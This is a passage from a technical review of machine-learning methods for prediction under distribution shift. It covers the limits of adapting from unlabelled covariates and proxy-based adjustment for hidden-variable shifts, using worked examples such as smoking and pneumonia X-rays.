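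Replacing the learned summary with a fixed one, made up of averages and category shares, barely changed the error of EACS, which was 0.6152, but raised the contextual predictor's error to 1.1792. Most of the increase came from Alaska, where its error was 24.11, compared with 0.89 for EACS and 0.78 for least squares. The contextual predictor's error averaged 0.72 across the other 50 environments.

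Alaska's summary lies far outside the range of the training states, so the contextual predictor had to extrapolate. Suppose the coefficient on working hours is 1.0 in a state where 1% of workers are in fishing and 1.1 in a state where 2% are. A straight line through these points gives 1.9 for a state where 10% are, although no data support that value. With hundreds of covariates and summary statistics, many such errors can add up. EACS cannot fail in this way, because its weights stay between 0 and 1 even when the summary is unlike any in training.

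### Two shifts that no covariates can distinguish

Some shifts are impossible to tell apart even with unlimited unlabelled data. Zuo and Wang prove this with two environments, both with m = 0. One adds independent normal noise of variance w to C1, and the other adds the same amount of noise to X.

In both environments, C2 and X are jointly normal with mean 0. C2 has variance 1, X has variance 3 + w, and their covariance is −1. Means, variances and covariances determine a joint normal distribution, so the two covariate distributions are identical.

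The relation between X and Y depends on which variable the noise is added to. Noise on C1 passes into both X and Y and makes X more informative about Y, while noise on X is unrelated to Y and makes X less informative. The table gives the risks for w = 4.

| Predictor | Noise on C1 | Noise on X |
|---|---|---|
| C2 | 6 | 2 |
| 1.625·C2 + 0.625·X (ERM) | 2.09 | 3.09 |
| 1.5·C2 + 0.5·X | 2.5 | 2.5 |
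| Best predictor if the shift is known | 1.83 | 1.83 |

Keeping X is better for every w when the noise is on C1, but dropping X is better for w above 1.2 when the noise is on X. A rule that uses only unlabelled covariates has the same input in both environments, so it must pick the same subset in both, and for w above 1.2 that subset is wrong in one of them. Choosing at random does not help, because the probability of picking each subset is still the same in both environments.

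The problem also affects methods that do not choose subsets. The best predictor is C2 + (5/6)(X + C2) when the noise is on C1, and C2 + (1/6)(X + C2) when it is on X. These differ by (2/3)(X + C2), which has a mean square of 2.67. A predictor's excess risk in each environment is its mean squared distance from the best predictor there. For any predictor, the larger of these two distances is at least a quarter of 2.67, or 0.67. Every method that uses only unlabelled covariates from the new environment therefore has a risk of at least 2.5 in one of the two environments. The third predictor in the table reaches this limit. The unavoidable excess risk grows roughly in proportion to w.

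Mean shifts cause the same difficulty, which is why the matching formula fails when X shifts directly. If the mean of either C1 or X rises by 2, the risks of C2 and ERM are again those in the table.

For linear predictors in a linear model, Zuo and Wang give a condition that rules out such ties. Any two shifts with the same effect on the covariates' means must have the same effect on the mean of Y. Likewise, any two with the same effect on the covariates' variances and covariances must have the same effect on the covariances between Y and the covariates. Only an unobserved cause of Y can violate this condition, because a shift in an observed covariate is visible in that covariate.

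### What would break the tie?

With a few labels from the new environment, we could distinguish the two shifts. If we know that one of them has occurred, with w = 4, a likelihood comparison based on ten labelled cases identifies the right one about 96% of the time.

Knowledge of the system can also help determine which shift occurred. If X is a laboratory measurement and the new hospital uses the same instrument and procedure as the old ones, extra noise in X is unlikely, so the greater spread probably comes from C1. Past environments can show which shift has been more common, but a rule that assumes the more common shift will be wrong whenever the rarer one occurs.

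Another option is to record a second proxy for C1 with its own independent noise. If C1 becomes more variable, the covariance between the two proxies rises from 1 to 5. If only X becomes noisier, the covariance stays at 1.

Some methods break the tie by assumption. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues look for combinations of covariates that predict Y in the labelled data, and penalise combinations whose mean squares or products differ between the old and new environments. In the two-cause example with w = 4, a heavy penalty would eliminate X and leave only C2. This is a good choice if the noise is on X, but if the noise is on C1, the risk is 6 instead of the achievable value of about 2.

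### When only a hidden variable shifts

Proxy-based adaptation makes the opposite assumption, that the environments differ only in the distribution of a hidden variable U and that all observed variables keep their distribution given U. This rules out a noisier instrument in the new environment, so any change in the distribution of the covariates must come from a change in the distribution of U.

Suppose U is whether a patient smokes, which the records omit. At the training hospital, 20% of patients smoke. A shadow appears on 60% of smokers' X-rays and 20% of non-smokers'. Among patients with the shadow, 50% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have pneumonia. So 28% of patients have the shadow, and of those, 43% smoke and 27% have pneumonia.

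At a new hospital, 44% of unlabelled X-rays show the shadow. Because the shadow is as common as before within each group, 60% of patients there must smoke. Write P for the training hospital and Q for the new one. Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, use the adjustment

Q(Y given x) ∝ Σ_u P(Y given x, u) · P(u given x) · Q(u)/P(u).

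The ratio Q(u)/P(u) is 3 for smokers and 0.5 for non-smokers. Reweighting the two groups raises the share of smokers among patients with the shadow from 43% to 82%, and the probability of pneumonia from 27% to 43%.

All of this requires separate figures for smokers and non-smokers, which are hard to get when the data don't record who smokes. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recover them using two additional variables in the training data. One is a proxy W, which depends on U and is otherwise unconnected to the remaining variables. For example, a patient's region might be a proxy for income. The other is a concept C, such as a physician's summary, which must carry all of X's influence on Y.

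For discrete data, the estimation works as follows.

1. Choose one value c of the concept and one value y of the target. Tabulate X against W for training cases with C = c, then again for those that also have Y = y.
2. Compare the tables. Each hidden group contributes to both, but its contribution to the second is multiplied by P(y given c, u). An eigendecomposition, a standard matrix calculation, uses these different multipliers to separate the groups and gives P(W given U).
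3. Use P(W given U) to calculate P(U given X) and P(Y given X, U).
4. Compare how often each value of X occurs in the old and new environments, and solve for Q(U)/P(U).
5. Put the results into the adjustment formula.

The calculation does not show which group is the smokers, but this does not affect the result because the formula sums over all the groups. The calculation requires that U have no more values than X or W, that the multipliers in step 2 differ between groups, and that every group in the new environment also occur in training. These assumptions are usually impossible to test because U is unobserved.

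In a simulation, the share of one hidden group rose from 10% to 90%, and the adjustment reduced the root-mean-square error in the estimated probabilities from 0.194 to 0.056. With continuous covariates, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used a neural network to model the hidden groups. Their method had an AUROC of 0.81 in the new environment, compared with 0.69 for ERM and 0.92 for a model trained on labels from that environment. Correcting for label shift instead gave 0.68, and correcting for covariate shift gave 0.33.

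### Predicting without recovering the hidden variable

Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, avoid estimating the hidden groups. They look for a bridge function h(w, x) whose average over the proxy equals the mean of Y:

E_e[Y given x] = Σ_w h(w, x) · P_e(w given x).

The function h is the same in every environment, and only the distribution of the proxy changes. Once h is known, predicting in a new environment requires the proxy and covariates from that environment, but no labels.

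In the smoking example, suppose the proxy is whether a patient lives in a particular district, as 80% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers do. Suppose also that there is a second training hospital, where half the patients smoke. The table describes patients with the shadow.

| Hospital | Live in the district | Have pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| First training hospital | 51.4% | 27.1% |
| Second training hospital | 67.5% | 40.0% |
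| New hospital | 70.9% | 42.7% |

All three hospitals lie on the line

share with pneumonia = 0.8 · (share in the district) − 0.14.

The two training hospitals determine this line, and we can then calculate the new hospital's pneumonia rate from its patients' addresses. Here h is 0.66 for residents of the district and −0.14 for everyone else, so the values of h need not be probabilities.

In the two-cause example, take C2 as the covariate and X + C2, which is C1 plus noise, as the proxy. The bridge function is C2 + (X + C2), or 2·C2 + X, which is also the V-REx solution. Averaging the bridge function over the proxy in a new environment gives C2 + m, with a risk of 2. The matching formula has a lower risk of 1.5 because it also uses each case's own value of X.

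Tsai and colleagues' method needs only one training environment if the concept is available in both environments, and U can then be continuous. Without the concept, the method needs at least as many training environments as U has values. If U is continuous, no finite number is enough in general, unless an assumption like linearity in the two-cause example restricts the possible bridge functions.

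Their multi-environment method had the highest AUROC among the adaptation methods in three simulated tasks, although its margin over pooled ERM ranged from 0.08 down to 0.01. They also tested both versions on chest X-rays, resampling the data to change how a normal result related to patients' sex, with age as the proxy. The version with concepts, taken from radiologists' reports, recovered much of the lost performance, but the version with two training environments failed.

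Tsai and colleagues suggest that the environments may have been too few or too similar. In the smoking example, if the two training hospitals had nearly the same share of patients from the district, a small sampling error in either pneumonia rate would change the slope of the line considerably. In the X-ray experiment, the hidden variable had a probability of 0.1 in one training environment and 0.2 in the other.

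A proxy may also fail to distinguish some values of U. Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026), in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, give the example of an inspector who cannot distinguish some drone manufacturers by quality. They group the hidden values that the proxy cannot separate, and prove that the best predictor is still identifiable if the training environments mix these groups in sufficiently different ways. This requires that differences within a group do not matter for Y, because otherwise a change in the mix within a group would alter Y without changing the proxy. In most of their tests, their method had lower errors than that of Tsai and colleagues, but it also used a few labels from the new environment, and the hidden variables and outcomes were all simulated.

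### Making do with one additional variable

Prashant, Khatami and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, need only a proxy for the hidden variable in the training data, not in the new environment. Unlabelled data from several other sources can replace the proxy. The hidden variable must have finitely many values, each with its own pattern of proxy values, and the proxy must be independent of the covariates given the hidden variable.

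The method has three stages:

1. A neural network learns to predict the proxy from X by way of a small number of hidden groups. It outputs the probability of each group given X, and a matrix gives the distribution of the proxy in each group.
2. A separate predictor of Y, called an expert, is trained for each group. The overall prediction is their average, weighted by the group probabilities.
3. In the new environment, the distribution of X shows how common each group has become, as in the smoking example. The method adjusts the weights and leaves the experts unchanged.

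Many different groupings can fit the proxy equally well in the first stage. To choose between them, Prashant and colleagues assume that each group has some cases that almost certainly belong to it. These clear cases then have the same proxy distribution as their group. Any other grouping that fits the data must use more extreme distributions, so the method penalises extreme ones. The assumption is more plausible when there are many informative covariates. If the clearest case for a group belongs to it with probability η, the error in the group probabilities is at most of order (1 − η)/(2η − 1). This bound is zero at η = 1 and grows without limit as η approaches 1/2.

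On simulated data with a proxy, the method was 89.6% accurate and ERM was 48.4% accurate, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The table gives accuracy on five tasks built from US census records.

| Task | ERM | Best other baseline | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 67.0% | 70.2% | 70.9% |
| Income | 80.5% | 85.6% | 88.3% |
| Change of address | 75.5% | 75.1% | 75.8% |
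| Public health insurance | 77.6% | 78.0% | 80.9% |
| Long commute | 55.2% | 56.2% | 65.8% |

The method performed best on every task, even though IRM and V-REx could use the true hidden groups during training. But the shifts were artificial and extreme. In three of the tasks, a group that made up 5% of the training data made up 95% of the test data, and two of those tasks used a synthetic proxy. Zuo and Wang found almost no benefit from adaptation when they predicted incomes across real states, which suggests that adaptation may help much less under natural shifts between states. The comparison with Tsai and colleagues' method is also not very informative, because that method received random noise in place of a variable it needs.

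### Unlabelled examples as context

Large language models can adapt to examples in their prompt without changing their parameters. *Context is Environment* (Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to distribution shift. Its method, in-context risk minimisation, trains a model to predict Y from a case's covariates together with earlier unlabelled cases from the same environment. As more cases arrive, the predictions should approach those of the best model for that environment. In the two-cause example, the average of X over the earlier cases would estimate m, the only unknown in the best prediction. Gupta and colleagues report significant improvements in new environments.

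Such a model is a contextual predictor that learns its own summary, so it too may have to extrapolate in an unfamiliar environment. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) examines when context can help. If one X-ray is enough to identify its hospital, further X-rays add nothing about the environment. The more the environments' covariates overlap, the more cases the model needs to tell the environments apart. The paper also uses the context to detect unfamiliar environments, so that the user can switch to another model. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) treats in-context learning in general as this kind of problem, in which a model maps the distribution of examples in its prompt to a predictor.

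The impossibility argument still applies to a more powerful model. Noise on C1 and noise on X produce contexts with the same distribution, so the model cannot adapt correctly to both unless the context includes some labels or another source of information about C1.
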